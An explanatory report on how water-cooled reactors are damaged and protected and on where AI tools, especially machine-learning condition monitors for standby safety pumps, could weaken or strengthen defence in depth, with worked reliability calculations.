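# Physical damage from AI in nuclear power plant operations, compared with conventional reactor accidents

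## How reactors are damaged and protected, and where AI enters

Artificial intelligence (AI) is entering nuclear power plants as software that searches documents, monitors machinery, advises operators and, in experiments, adjusts reactor power. Physical damage from AI is harm to a plant's machinery, fuel or reactor core that results when a person or machine acts on a wrong output from such software. As of late 2026, US operators do not let AI operate the controls of commercial plants, so the evidence about such damage comes from simulations, tests at research reactors, regulators' studies and the record of conventional accidents. Conventional accidents are relevant because overheated fuel fails in the same few ways, whatever caused the overheating.

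### How a water-cooled reactor makes power

Most commercial reactors use ordinary water to carry heat out of the core. The fuel is uranium in ceramic pellets, stacked in slender metal tubes about 12 feet (3.7 metres) long. The *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls the tube the cladding and the filled, welded tube a fuel rod. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split releases heat and more neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. Control rods absorb neutrons, and operators move them to hold this chain reaction steady or stop it.

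In a pressurized-water reactor, according to the NRC, water under pressure carries heat from the core to a steam generator, where it boils a separate stream of water. That steam turns the turbine and condenses, and pumps return the water to the steam generator. In a boiling-water reactor, water turns partly to steam as it rises through the core, so no second stream is needed, according to the NRC's *Boiling Water Reactors*. In both designs, about a third of the heat becomes electricity, so a core that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat supplies roughly 1,000 megawatts of electricity.

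Fuel stays intact as long as the water removes heat as fast as the pellets produce it. That balance can be upset if the pellets produce more heat or the water removes less.

One cause of fuel damage is too much power. Pulling out a control rod raises reactivity, the measure of how far the chain reaction is from steady, and power climbs. The fuel pellets heat up and swell, and they can split the cladding from inside. The water can also fail to cool the fuel properly, even at full flow. Past a certain heat flow, the steam bubbles on a fuel rod merge into a continuous film. Steam carries heat far less well than water, so the temperature of the cladding under the film can jump by hundreds of degrees.

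The other is too little cooling. A pipe breaks or the pumps stop, the water boils down, and the tops of the rods stand in steam. At somewhere around 800 °C the cladding softens, balloons and bursts. Above about 1,200 °C a chemical reaction takes over, in which zirconium, the main metal of the cladding, strips oxygen from steam:

Zr + 2 H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2 H₂

The reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up, and hydrogen, which can explode elsewhere in the plant. The cladding melts at about 1,850 °C and the pellets at about 2,800 °C.

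### Decay heat

Too little cooling is the harder of the two problems because shutting down the reactor does not solve it. A trip, or scram, is a rapid shutdown that drives the control rods in and ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products that have built up in the fuel keep giving off heat. *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026) puts this decay heat at 6 to 7% of the reactor's operating power, or 180 to 210 megawatts for a 3,000-megawatt core.

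The Way-Wigner approximation describes how it falls off:

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ the power before shutdown, t the time since shutdown and T the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a 3,000-megawatt core that has run for 500 days, T is 43.2 million seconds, and the second term in the bracket stays close to 0.030 throughout the first day after shutdown.

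| Time after shutdown | t^(−0.2) | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water it can boil away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.000 | 6.4% | 192 MW | 85 kg per second |
| 1 hour | 0.194 | 1.1% | 33 MW | 14 kg per second |
| 1 day | 0.103 | 0.5% | 14.5 MW | 6 kg per second |

The last column assumes water already at its boiling point at atmospheric pressure. The total heat released in the first hour equals what the core makes in about 50 seconds at full power, enough to boil away some 67 tonnes of water.

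These figures are estimates. Homo Deus Lab's *Decay Heat Simulator*, an educational web page that uses the same formula and the same 500 days, gives 45 megawatts after one hour and 25 after one day. Neither number follows from the formula, though 45 megawatts matches a common rule of thumb of 1.5% after an hour. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, a note on research-reactor fuel, describes such formulas as useful for only a few days after shutdown and says they tend to overestimate the heat, by up to a factor of two. Even so, the plant has to remove tens of megawatts of heat an hour after shutdown. Otherwise, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, core temperatures rise until the fuel melts.

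Decay heat falls steeply after a trip, so a software error that stops cooling for an hour is far more dangerous right after the trip than a week later.

### Barriers, layers, and two kinds of system

Radioactive material has to pass three barriers to reach the public: the fuel cladding, the coolant boundary and the containment. The coolant boundary consists of the reactor vessel, its pipes and, in a pressurized-water reactor, thousands of thin steam-generator tubes. The containment is a sealed building of steel or reinforced concrete.

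Defence in depth protects those barriers with several independent layers, so that no single failure leads to a release. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts five layers. Sound design and maintenance prevent abnormal conditions, and control equipment and operators catch those that still occur. Safety systems deal with the accidents that designers planned for. Further equipment and procedures limit accidents that the safety systems can't control, and emergency plans protect people nearby if the other layers fail.

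Redundant components protect a reactor only to the extent that they fail independently. When several fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. For example, the same bad batch of grease could disable all four pumps in a set. A related problem is the latent failure, a fault that nobody notices until the component is needed. Standby equipment is especially prone to latent failures because a broken pump looks much like a working one while it sits idle.

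A nuclear plant's control systems continuously adjust feedwater flow, coolant pressure, rod position and turbine speed to keep the plant in the state its operators want. Its safety systems are mostly on standby, and the accident analysis relies on them to shut down and cool the reactor. They include the trip system, the emergency cooling pumps and the diesel generators that power the pumps. US rules require designers to separate the two kinds of system, so that a control fault doesn't stop the safety systems from acting, and to build safety systems that still work after any single failure inside them. A common arrangement has four sensors for each important quantity and trips the reactor when any two read past the limit.

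Accident analysts assume that control systems will fail in harmful ways. One of their standard cases is a rod-control system that keeps pulling rods out when it should stop. The best general argument for tolerating AI in ordinary control is that the plant can already survive a control system that does the wrong thing. This argument holds only if the software's worst behaviour is no worse than the failure the analysts assumed, and if the plant starts within its operating limits, the bounds on power, temperature and other quantities that the analysis takes as given. A program that gradually moves the plant to the edge of those limits, or misreports where they are, can invalidate the analysis without interfering with a safety system.

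### Accident categories

Every accident sequence begins with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power. Accident categories differ in how often analysts expect the event and how much of the protection works afterwards.

Anticipated transients are upsets that designers expect at least once in the life of a plant. For example, if the turbine suddenly stops taking steam, heat builds up in the reactor coolant, pressure rises and the reactor trips, but no fuel should fail.

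Design-basis accidents are much rarer, and safety systems must be able to handle them. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the emergency pumps have to refill the vessel before the cladding overheats. The standard reactivity accident in a pressurized-water reactor is control rod ejection, in which the housing above a rod breaks and coolant pressure shoots the rod out of the core in about a tenth of a second.

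Failure to trip is an anticipated transient in which the control rods stay out of the core. It nearly happened in February 1983 at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey. The same part had jammed in both trip breakers, so they stuck closed when the automatic signal arrived, and operators tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. The breaker failure was both latent and common-cause, and it disabled the automatic trip, which every other analysis relies on.

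A station blackout is the loss of both grid power and the plant's own emergency alternating-current supply. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel still produces decay heat, and most of the pumps that would remove it have no power. Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 is the best-known example. A severe accident is any accident that goes beyond the design basis and badly damages the core, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979.

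US limits dating from 1974 restrict damage to the cladding in loss-of-coolant accidents. The cladding's temperature may not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), oxidation may not consume more than 17% of its thickness at any point, and the hydrogen produced may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The first two limits exist because hot, oxidized cladding turns brittle and can shatter when cold emergency water reaches it. In a rod ejection, the danger comes from a burst of energy in the fuel pellet, so current US guidance instead caps the fuel's heat content at 230 calories per gram.

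Meeting such limits shows that a plant can survive the accidents on the list. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often something worse might happen by calculating how frequently chains of failures would lead to core damage or a release. The usual target for each reactor is less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of operation, and internationally one per 100,000 years for new designs. If all 94 US reactors had a rate of exactly one per 10,000 years, the country could expect one such accident roughly every hundred years. The calculation needs a failure rate for each component and each human action. Decades of plant records supply many of these rates, but no comparable record exists for AI.

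### Three grades of damage

Equipment damage is harm to plant machinery, such as a pump, turbine or steam generator, that leaves the fuel intact. Fuel damage occurs when the cladding around some of the fuel fails and lets radioactive material into the coolant. Core damage is overheating that destroys a large part of the core and can melt it.

In February 2021, a fuel element partly melted in the test reactor at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Staff had failed to latch it after refuelling, and it slipped out of place and lost its coolant flow. The rest of the core survived. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* still lists oversight of the reactor's restart among its safety and regulatory issues.

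Equipment damage can be severe without a radiological accident, because safety systems are designed to protect fuel and people, not the turbine. Salem again provides an example, this time at Unit 2 in November 1991. Three valves that should have helped to cut off steam to the turbine all stuck, the turbine ran far above its rated speed, and its blades tore through the casing and started fires. The reactor tripped as it should have and no radioactive material escaped, but the unit stayed shut for about half a year.

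At the San Onofre plant in California, a replacement steam generator began to leak in January 2012, within a year of entering service. The manufacturer's computer code had underestimated how fast steam would flow between the tubes, and the tubes vibrated and wore each other thin. Very little radioactive material escaped, but the owner retired both reactors the following year, at a cost of billions of dollars. The code was conventional engineering software, used in a design office years before the leak. Most nuclear AI today is used in roughly the same kind of setting, away from the control room.

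### Narrow machine learning and language models

"AI" here covers two kinds of program, predictive models and generative models. Dudenhoeffer (2025), in *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector*, defines narrow AI as a system trained for a single task and unable to work outside it. Most industrial uses have involved predictive models of this sort, which use patterns in historical and live data to estimate, for example, when a bearing will wear out. Generative models produce new content from what they have learned. Large language models, which write text in answer to requests, are the generative models that matter in a nuclear plant.

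This difference affects what a plant can prove about a program. In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology argues that engineers can to some extent validate a machine-learning program like other deterministic software, since it gives the same output for the same input. A language model can produce fluent falsehoods, so nobody can trust it completely. Bye contrasts a system that answers correctly 94% of the time with nuclear process control, where tolerable failure rates are around one in a million. The two figures probably count different things (answers in one case, hours or demands in the other), but the failure rates differ by nearly five orders of magnitude, which is too much for the units to explain.

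Bye's more favorable judgment of narrow machine learning needs more caution, because a repeatable model can still be wrong. A model that receives an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike its training data, may give the same wrong answer every time and still pass any test of determinism. Operators need to know how the model behaves in conditions missing from its training data. Accidents are likely to be among them, because nuclear plants have produced very little accident data.

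### Where AI sits in the plant

Bye sorts the uses of AI starting from the control loop, defined as the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time, and includes human operators in it. At the loop's centre are simple automatic controllers, such as one that keeps the water in a tank at a set level. Around these Bye draws a safety loop for emergency shutdown, then the control room, and finally people's offline work. The scheme gives AI five positions.

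The outermost is offline work with documents, where language models are already in commercial use. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported in August that the start-up Atomic Canyon was offering its assistant, NIVA, across the US fleet. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, half of the product answers questions from regulatory guides and technical reports, and the other half deals with operating experience. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* article as saying that by October nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools and most had accepted. The same article says that the language models from Atomic Canyon and its competitor Nuclearn report to humans and are kept well away from plant operations. The industry has taken up these tools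 quickly, given that as recently as April 2025 Dudenhoeffer described significant adoption of generative models there as infrequent.

Bye sees no regulatory concern in a tool that only helps engineers search past events. But AI used in design may build assumptions into a plant that later turn out to be false, leaving latent failures for operators to discover. San Onofre shows that false design assumptions can lead to damage even without AI. The US project described in World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* aims to use AI in designing, licensing, building and operating reactors, with humans in the loop.

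Narrow machine learning has long been used for condition monitoring, which means judging a machine's health from its sensor readings while it runs. Bye traces this work at Norway's Halden project back to the 1990s, and it is also in commercial use. Verdantix's *Nuclear's comeback needs a two-way power exchange with AI* reports that AI at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania flagged miscalibrated sensors before they could force costly cuts in power. Verdantix is an analyst firm, and its figures for savings are projections. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* mentions a program that the operators Constellation and Southern Nuclear developed with the company Blue Wave AI Labs. It forecasts how close a boiling-water reactor will run to its thermal limits, the operating limits that keep fuel from overheating. Overestimating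 the distance to those limits can reduce the reactor's actual margin, while underestimating it wastes fuel.

Bye expects human oversight to be easier here than in the control room because the engineers who use such tools have time to think. The stakes are not necessarily lower, though. If a monitor classifies a failing emergency pump as healthy, the engineer has no reason to investigate it.

AI enters the control loop when it advises operators. It could filter the many alarms that sound during an upset, suggest a diagnosis, or guide operators through procedures. The evidence on these uses is mostly experimental. An Argonne tool to help operators had not reached a commercial plant by April 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* describes Nuclearn and GSE Solutions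 adding AI to training simulators. Simple warning systems are further along. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, an older article, compares the industry's use of AI to a car's collision warning, which alerts the driver but does not brake. Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom says that AI assists its operators while people make the final decisions on safety, though the source, Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Энергия атома и сила кода*, reads like an advertisement.

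How well a person placed between the program and the plant can protect the plant depends on how well they judge the program. Bye distinguishes a system's trustworthiness from a user's trust in it. Operators may believe a tool that is wrong or ignore one that is right. Bye also worries that operators who have spent years monitoring may no longer be able to step in, and asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight".

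In automatic control, the program acts on the plant itself. Bye's example of a learned controller, a control program trained on data, is from the chemical industry, where one held the level of a tank that a classic controller could not manage. In a nuclear plant, Bye would want to confine such a controller to few inputs and outputs, test it thoroughly, and have separate safety systems in case it still failed. No US commercial reactor is run by a learned controller. In 2026, engineers at Purdue University adjusted the power of a small research reactor remotely and automatically (Patel, 2026, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*). Other trials of learned controllers have used simulators.

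The innermost position is protection, the system that trips the reactor and starts emergency cooling. Designers secure it with diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Parts of the industry still distrust ordinary digital electronics in this role, and Bye concludes that the industry is not ready for AI there. Bye also mentions a proposal by the researcher R. Winther that might allow it: an unsafe AI could work inside a safe architecture, provided that the claim of safety rests entirely on conventional systems running in parallel. This seems right, but it means that the AI earns no safety credit and that someone must show it cannot interfere with the conventional systems.

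A tool can also change position without any change to its code. Bye's example is the search engine for past events. Offline, it helps an engineer write a report. If it is connected to the control room to advise operators during an upset, it is inside the control loop, where stricter requirements apply. Bye therefore rejects the slogan that AI "redefines operational boundaries" and wants plants to draw the boundaries first, according to risk, and then determine the requirements for the software inside each one. The difficulty is noticing when a tool has crossed a boundary. An engineer who reads an AI summary in the afternoon and uses it to brief the night shift has connected the tool to operations in a way that no wiring diagram shows.

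## A machine-learning monitor on safety pumps and valves

A nuclear plant's emergency pumps stand idle almost all the time, and the surest way to check that one works is to run it. *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing* (Godbole, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the US rule. Every three months, staff run each pump in the plant's inservice testing program for at least two minutes and compare its flow or pressure with a reference value. Pumps that run more often in normal service can be exempt. The tests take labour and are done on schedule regardless of the pump's condition.

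Condition-monitoring software could let plants test pumps and valves less often. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) lists an alternative to quarterly tests of check valves, which let water through in one direction only, among the NRC's current projects. The reactor company TerraPower intends to go further and meet the testing code at its planned Natrium plant in Wyoming through continuous monitoring, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026). Such a monitor could report a broken pump as healthy after the plant has given up the test that would have exposed the fault.

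### The NRC's anomaly detector

NRC staff built a machine-learning monitor to learn what such tools can and can't do. *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor Recirculation Pumps* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on the two pumps that drive water through the core of a simulated boiling-water reactor. These pumps run whenever the reactor is at power, so the study did not test standby pumps. It also did not include valves.

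The data came from a training simulator, which ran at full power for about four hours and recorded 46 quantities once a second, giving 14,878 readings of each. The staff chose seven of these quantities: the reactor's power and, for each pump, the flow and the pressures at the upper and lower shaft seals. They trained the detector only on those four hours, which contained no faults.

The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. It works on a short window of readings at a time (the staff tried 10, 15 and 20 seconds). Because training covers only healthy operation, the network becomes good at rebuilding healthy readings and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The mean squared error measures how badly:

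MSE = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is an actual reading, x̂ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of it, and N is the number of readings. In healthy operation, the error averaged 0.618, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The detector raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold.

A separate network, the classifier, then identifies the fault. The staff simulated 3,000 short faults for it, 500 of each of six kinds. The six kinds were a runaway, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure on each of the two pumps. Severity ranged from 0.1% to 50%. The classifier always picks one of the six, even when neither pump has a fault, so it depends on the detector to screen out normal operation.

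In 27 test runs of one hour each, the detector detected the fault and the classifier identified it correctly every time. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average, but one case in twenty took more than about 42 seconds.

Villarreal and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. The study's most useful evidence on false alarms is their description of how they set the threshold. They first set it at the highest error in the training data, but the detector flagged healthy operation. This is to be expected, because if healthy readings keep varying in the same way, about one of the next 14,878 will exceed the highest of the last 14,878, which means an alarm roughly every four hours. They therefore doubled the threshold. That put it at least ten standard deviations above the average healthy error, so the detector can miss small faults. The 27 runs aren't enough to determine whether doubling was sufficient.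 Together they contain about eight and a half hours of operation before the faults began, all from the same starting point in the simulator, which is too little to distinguish a monitor with one false alarm a day from one with one a year.

The staff then tried a fault outside the original six, a leaking tube in a heat exchanger. The detector could not distinguish the leak from normal operation. When they trained a new classifier with the leak as a seventh fault, it performed worse, including on the original six. Their explanation is that the seven chosen readings did not capture the effects of the leak. If so, more training on the same readings would not have helped. Someone would have had to anticipate the leak and pick a sensor that responds to it.

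The 27 successes also came under easy conditions. Every fault happened instantly, whereas a bearing can wear for months. The reactor was always at full power, although real plants also run for weeks at declining power before refuelling. Simulated readings are clean and evenly spaced, and neither network has processed data from a real plant. Idaho National Laboratory has tested a different anomaly detector on plant data, which totalled more than 1,000 sensor-hours according to the NRC's summary of the May 2026 meeting. If the data came from 50 sensors, 1,000 sensor-hours would cover 20 hours of operation.

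### Idaho National Laboratory's leak estimator

Godbole and colleagues, most of them at Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, studied the reactor coolant pump of a pressurized-water reactor, a safety-related component. Inside the pump, a small heat exchanger called the thermal barrier protects the bearings from hot reactor water. A leak in it breaches the coolant boundary and lets reactor water into a separate cooling system. In the laboratory's simulator, the built-in alarms respond only to leaks above 50 gallons (190 litres) a minute. A neural network that could measure a leak of a few gallons a minute would give much earlier warning.

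The team simulated a leak that grew in steps from zero to 50 gallons a minute. They ran the simulation nine times, at three power levels and at the beginning, middle and end of the fuel's life. The network used 53 inputs, and its average error was about 0.02 gallons a minute for leaks of up to 5 gallons a minute.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because one of the 53 inputs is a flag inside the simulator that corresponds to the leak. The team's analysis repeatedly found the flag among the inputs that most influenced the predictions. No real pump supplies such a signal, which would reveal the leak without the network. The test data also came from the same nine runs as the training data. Even ordinary linear regression explained more than 99% of the variation in the small leaks, which suggests that the task was easy.

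The network's estimate sometimes rose before the leak did. The paper suggests that the network had picked up a precursor, but the simulator imposes the leak on command, so there is no physical precursor to detect. The flag or ordinary fitting error is a more likely explanation.

Training the network on leaks of up to 50 gallons a minute made it less accurate on small ones, because errors on large leaks dominated the quantity that training minimizes. For fuel in the middle of its life, the network tracked leaks in the low range well only up to about 1 gallon a minute. This finding should carry over to real pumps, where a model with excellent overall accuracy can be least accurate on the small, early faults that a monitor is meant to catch.

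### How a monitor misses a fault

The data in the NRC study did not include the tube leak. This problem is worse for standby pumps because an idle pump has no flow, vibration or bearing temperature to measure. Four two-minute tests a year yield eight minutes of running data. At that rate, a plant would need 31 years to collect as much data as the NRC detector had for training. Engineers could pool data from similar pumps or run longer tests. Some faults, such as an oil leak, can be detected while a pump is idle. For other faults, the monitor depends on data from the tests it is supposed to replace, so running fewer tests would leave it with less data.

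Slow deterioration can pass as normal if engineers keep retraining the model. They retrain it because healthy readings change with the seasons and the age of the fuel. If a pump loses 1% of its flow every quarter, and the monitor flags only changes of at least 2% from the previous quarter, the pump will lose 18% of its flow in five years without triggering an alarm. People also get used to gradual change, as staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did with signs of corrosion before 2002. The conventional test guards against this by using a fixed reference value, which plants renew only after a replacement, major maintenance or a similar change.

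Scott Nedrow of the vendor Curtiss-Wright told the NRC meeting that bad or unreliable instruments cause most of the alarms from the company's monitoring software. A sensor that sticks at a healthy value is more dangerous because it causes no alarm. Idaho's team tested its network by adding random errors of 10% to every input, and the estimates stayed accurate once the team had averaged 200 samples. Averaging cancels out random errors, but it doesn't correct a drifting sensor, which is wrong in the same direction every time.

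Cleaning the data may also remove the first signs of a fault, because a filter can discard odd readings as noise. *Technical Assessment of the Application of Digital Twin and Prognostic Tools* (Chen, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) lists noise reduction and the removal of outliers among the usual steps in preparing data.

Finally, staff can ignore the monitor when it is right. If a pump fails about once in 11 years and its monitor raises one false alarm a month, staff will deal with about 137 false alarms for every real failure. An engineer who dismisses every alarm will be right more than 99% of the time. One vendor that presented alongside Iyengar listed "alert noise" among the industry's common complaints, and another, Curtiss-Wright, cited a lack of follow-up and a shortage of time in its slides.

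### From a neglected linkage to a damaged core

Standby pumps deteriorate unnoticed even without AI. The V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina has an emergency feedwater pump driven by a steam turbine, so it can supply the steam generators even when the electric pumps have no power. A governor valve controls the turbine's speed by letting in more or less steam. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer*, inspectors concluded that the plant's operator, Dominion Energy, had failed since 2017 to plan or perform preventive maintenance on the linkage that moves this valve. In its reply to the NRC, Dominion summarized the binding in the linkage.

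The NRC rated the finding White, the second-lowest of four grades. The NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026) records a separate White finding on the same pump, issued earlier, in March 2026. An NRC follow-up inspection traced that one to incomplete instructions for a recurring overhaul. The NRC nevertheless concluded that the plant had operated safely in 2025. The plant had to test the pump periodically during the years of neglect, so tests evidently don't expose every weakness. However, a routine test at the same plant in November 2022 did reveal faulty fuel piping on an emergency diesel generator, according to the NRC.

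Suppose a plant had replaced most tests of such a pump with a monitor. The linkage stiffens, but because the pump is idle, no reading changes and the monitor still shows the pump as healthy. The fault is now a latent failure. Months later a storm cuts off grid power, which is the initiating event. The reactor trips, and the diesel generators fail to start.

The steam-driven pump starts normally. As the turbine speeds up, the governor valve has to reduce the steam flow, but its stiff linkage holds it open, so overspeed protection shuts the turbine down. With no feedwater, the steam generators can boil dry within an hour or two. The reactor coolant then heats up, its rising pressure opens relief valves, and water escapes as steam until the tops of the fuel rods are uncovered. The damage then proceeds as in any other loss of cooling.

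Operators have several chances to stop this sequence by resetting the turbine, repairing a diesel generator or connecting a portable pump, so one broken pump rarely leads to core damage on its own. The monitor removed a layer of defence in depth without anyone noticing, but it played no part in the storm or the diesel failures.

### What a longer test interval costs

A standard formula shows how much protection is at stake. Suppose that a standby pump fails at random at a rate of λ per hour and that staff test it every T hours. A failure occurs, on average, halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for T/2. The pump's unavailability, or the share of time during which it would not work if needed, is therefore about:

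U ≈ λT/2

A component with a failure rate λ of 0.00001 per hour fails about once in 11 years. Its unavailability U is 1.1% if it is tested quarterly (T = 2,190 hours) and 6.6% if it is tested every 18 months (T = 13,140 hours). With a monitor that detects most failures at once but misses a fraction m, only the missed failures stay hidden until the next test, so U ≈ mλT/2.

| Arrangement | Unavailability |
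|---|---|
| Quarterly test, no monitor | 1.1% |
| 18-month test, no monitor | 6.6% |
| 18-month test, monitor misses 50% | 3.3% |
| 18-month test, monitor misses 20% | 1.3% |
| 18-month test, monitor misses 10% | 0.7% |
| Quarterly test, monitor misses 20% | 0.2% |

These figures are illustrative. They leave out repair time and are calculated as if every test finds every fault, and the formula slightly overstates the results for long intervals. Since 18 months is six times as long as a quarter, the monitor has to miss fewer than one in six failures, or about 17%, to do better than the quarterly test. At 20% it does slightly worse. The safest arrangement is to keep the quarterly test and add the monitor, but that saves no testing labour.

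We don't know whether a real monitor would reach 17%. The NRC's detector caught all 27 faults of the kinds its designers anticipated, but missed the one kind they didn't expect. The miss rate on a working pump depends on how often the pump develops unanticipated faults.

An 18-month interval is plausible because plants can already lengthen some test intervals based on risk. The NRC's *Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* describes an acceptable approach for inservice testing, and NRC guidance also refers to an initiative that lets plants control how often they run surveillance tests.

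### The case for monitoring

A good argument for continuous monitoring is that it might trigger an alarm within seconds of a failure that a quarterly test would leave hidden for six or seven weeks on average. Chen and colleagues expect automatic, continuous analysis to give staff more timely information than periodic manual checks and to cut unnecessary maintenance.

Working power plants provide some support. Curtiss-Wright's slides describe an oil pump that tripped soon after starting, without an alarm, while the plant's control system still showed it as running. The company's software detected a rise of about 20 °F (11 °C) in the temperature of the bearing oil, and staff who went to look found the pump stopped. At another plant, a model from the vendor Metroscope for steady operation detected a loss of 6 megawatts from a leaking steam drain but could not identify which valve was responsible.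 A second model, which followed valve positions during start-ups, identified three drain valves that had stayed open. Both are vendors' accounts of their own successes, and because both involve equipment in use, they provide little evidence about a pump that sits idle for months.

Tests also do harm. Fast cold starts wear diesel engines, and in 1984 the NRC encouraged plants to make fewer of them. Staff can leave a valve in the wrong position after a test, creating the kind of latent failure the test was meant to find. A pump may also be out of service during a test, but this matters less because quarterly tests of four hours each take up only 16 hours a year, or 0.2% of the time.

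In the worked example, if wear from quarterly testing raised the pump's failure rate by more than 20%, the pump would be more reliable with an 18-month test interval and a monitor that misses 20% of failures. The better choice therefore depends on the share of failures the monitor misses and how many extra failures the tests cause, both of which vary by type of pump.

Chen and colleagues propose judging a monitor by whether it reduces failures that proper maintenance should have prevented. This is the right measure, but collecting enough data takes a long time. A plant with two of the pumps in the example would have about one failure every six years, while a fleet with 100 such pumps would have eight or nine a year. This is a strong reason to run one monitoring program across many plants.

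### One model for every pump

Sharing a model has a cost that the figures for a single pump don't show, because one blind spot can leave redundant pumps broken together. The beta-factor model of common-cause failure splits each pump's failure rate in two. A fraction β of failures has a shared cause and disables every pump at once, and the remainder strikes pumps one at a time. For two pumps, each with unavailability U, the chance that neither works is about:

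P ≈ [(1 − β)U]² + βU

If the pumps are tested quarterly and 5% of failures have a shared cause (β = 5%, a plausible value for pumps), independent failures contribute 0.011 percentage points to the probability of losing both pumps. Shared-cause failures contribute 0.055 percentage points, more than four fifths of the total.

If both pumps are on the 18-month schedule with a monitor that misses 20% of failures, and the misses fall evenly on shared and independent failures, the chance of losing both pumps rises only a little. In the worst case, the monitor misses every shared failure. This case is worth taking seriously because the wrong grease or a faulty batch of parts changes all the pumps alike, so none stands out from the others. If the defect was already there when engineers trained the model, it is also part of the model's baseline for normal operation.

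| Arrangement, with β = 5% | A given pump unavailable | Both pumps unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly test | 1.1% | 0.07% |
| 18-month test, misses spread evenly | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| 18-month test, all shared failures missed | 1.3% | 0.34% |

The risk of losing both pumps is now five times as high as with quarterly tests, although each pump is only slightly less reliable. The monitor catches most of the independent failures but not the shared ones, so β, the shared fraction of the remaining failures, has risen from 5% to 25%.

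In a recent inspection at another plant, the NRC found that staff had stored governors for a steam-driven feedwater pump without the oil the vendor recommends. Storing spare parts in the same wrong way can give the same defect to every machine that receives one.

The monitor can also fail as a whole, for example if its data feed freezes or an engineer sets the threshold too high for every pump. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being out of action for an 18-month interval and otherwise catches every fault. Each pump is still unavailable 1.3% of the time on average. Even if the pumps fail independently, the chance of finding both broken is 0.09%, compared with 0.02% if each pump had a separate monitor with the same average record.

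If a fleet shares one model, a faulty update could affect pumps at every site. According to the NRC, TerraPower hopes to eventually monitor nine units from one location. Nine simultaneous accidents would still be very unlikely because each reactor would need its own initiating event, though something like a regional blackout could hit several at once. More likely, the risk would rise slightly at every plant, and people would doubt the safety of all of them once someone discovered the error. A fleet also provides more failures for the model to learn from, and engineers who find a fault it misses at one plant can correct the model everywhere.

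Since 1993, NRC policy has required designers of digital protection systems to assume that an error in shared software could disable redundant channels together, to analyse accidents on that assumption, and to provide a different way to perform any safety function that would be lost. In 2023 the commissioners broadened the policy to let applicants use risk analysis to justify other measures. The policy is aimed at systems that control or protect the plant, so it may not apply to a monitor that only informs engineers, even though the monitor's errors can leave redundant pumps broken at the same time.

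The reasoning behind the policy still applies. A plant could use different methods, or at least different sensors, on different pumps. According to an industry report on cable monitoring that the NRC evaluated in 2026, no single technique suits every cable, and pumps are no simpler than cables. Staggering the tests would also help, because testing one pump can expose a fault common to all. A fleet with dozens of identical pumps could test a different one every week and find a shared defect quickly, while still leaving a long interval between tests of each pump.

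### The NRC's risk-informed graded approach

In February 2026 the NRC published a report on how much scrutiny a monitoring program should receive. Under its risk-informed graded approach, the amount of scrutiny depends on four factors, which Iyengar summarized in May.

- **Risk significance of the component.** The NRC already sorts equipment into four classes, from RISC-1, for safety-related components that matter greatly to risk, down to RISC-4, for components that are neither safety-related nor significant.
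- **Function of the monitor.** It may describe the present state of a component, diagnose a fault or predict one.
- **Significance of a failure.** Reviewers consider what would follow if the monitoring went wrong, such as an incorrect action or a malfunction.
- **Maturity of the technology.** The method may be proven or novel.

A monitor on the circulating water system, which cools the steam leaving the turbine, would probably rank low because the system is not safety-related and a missed fault would mostly just reduce electricity output. *Integrated Risk-Informed Condition Based Maintenance Capability and Automated Platform* describes a pilot on such a system with the operator PSEG Nuclear. A neural network used to justify fewer tests of an emergency feedwater pump would rank near the top, since the pump matters greatly in an accident, the method is new, and a missed fault may stay hidden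 until the pump has to run.

Grading by consequence makes sense, and it would direct most of the effort to the right monitors. The harm from a bad monitor is typically that a needed repair is not made, so reviewers should count a missed repair as an incorrect action. Villarreal and colleagues do warn of both missed and unneeded repairs.

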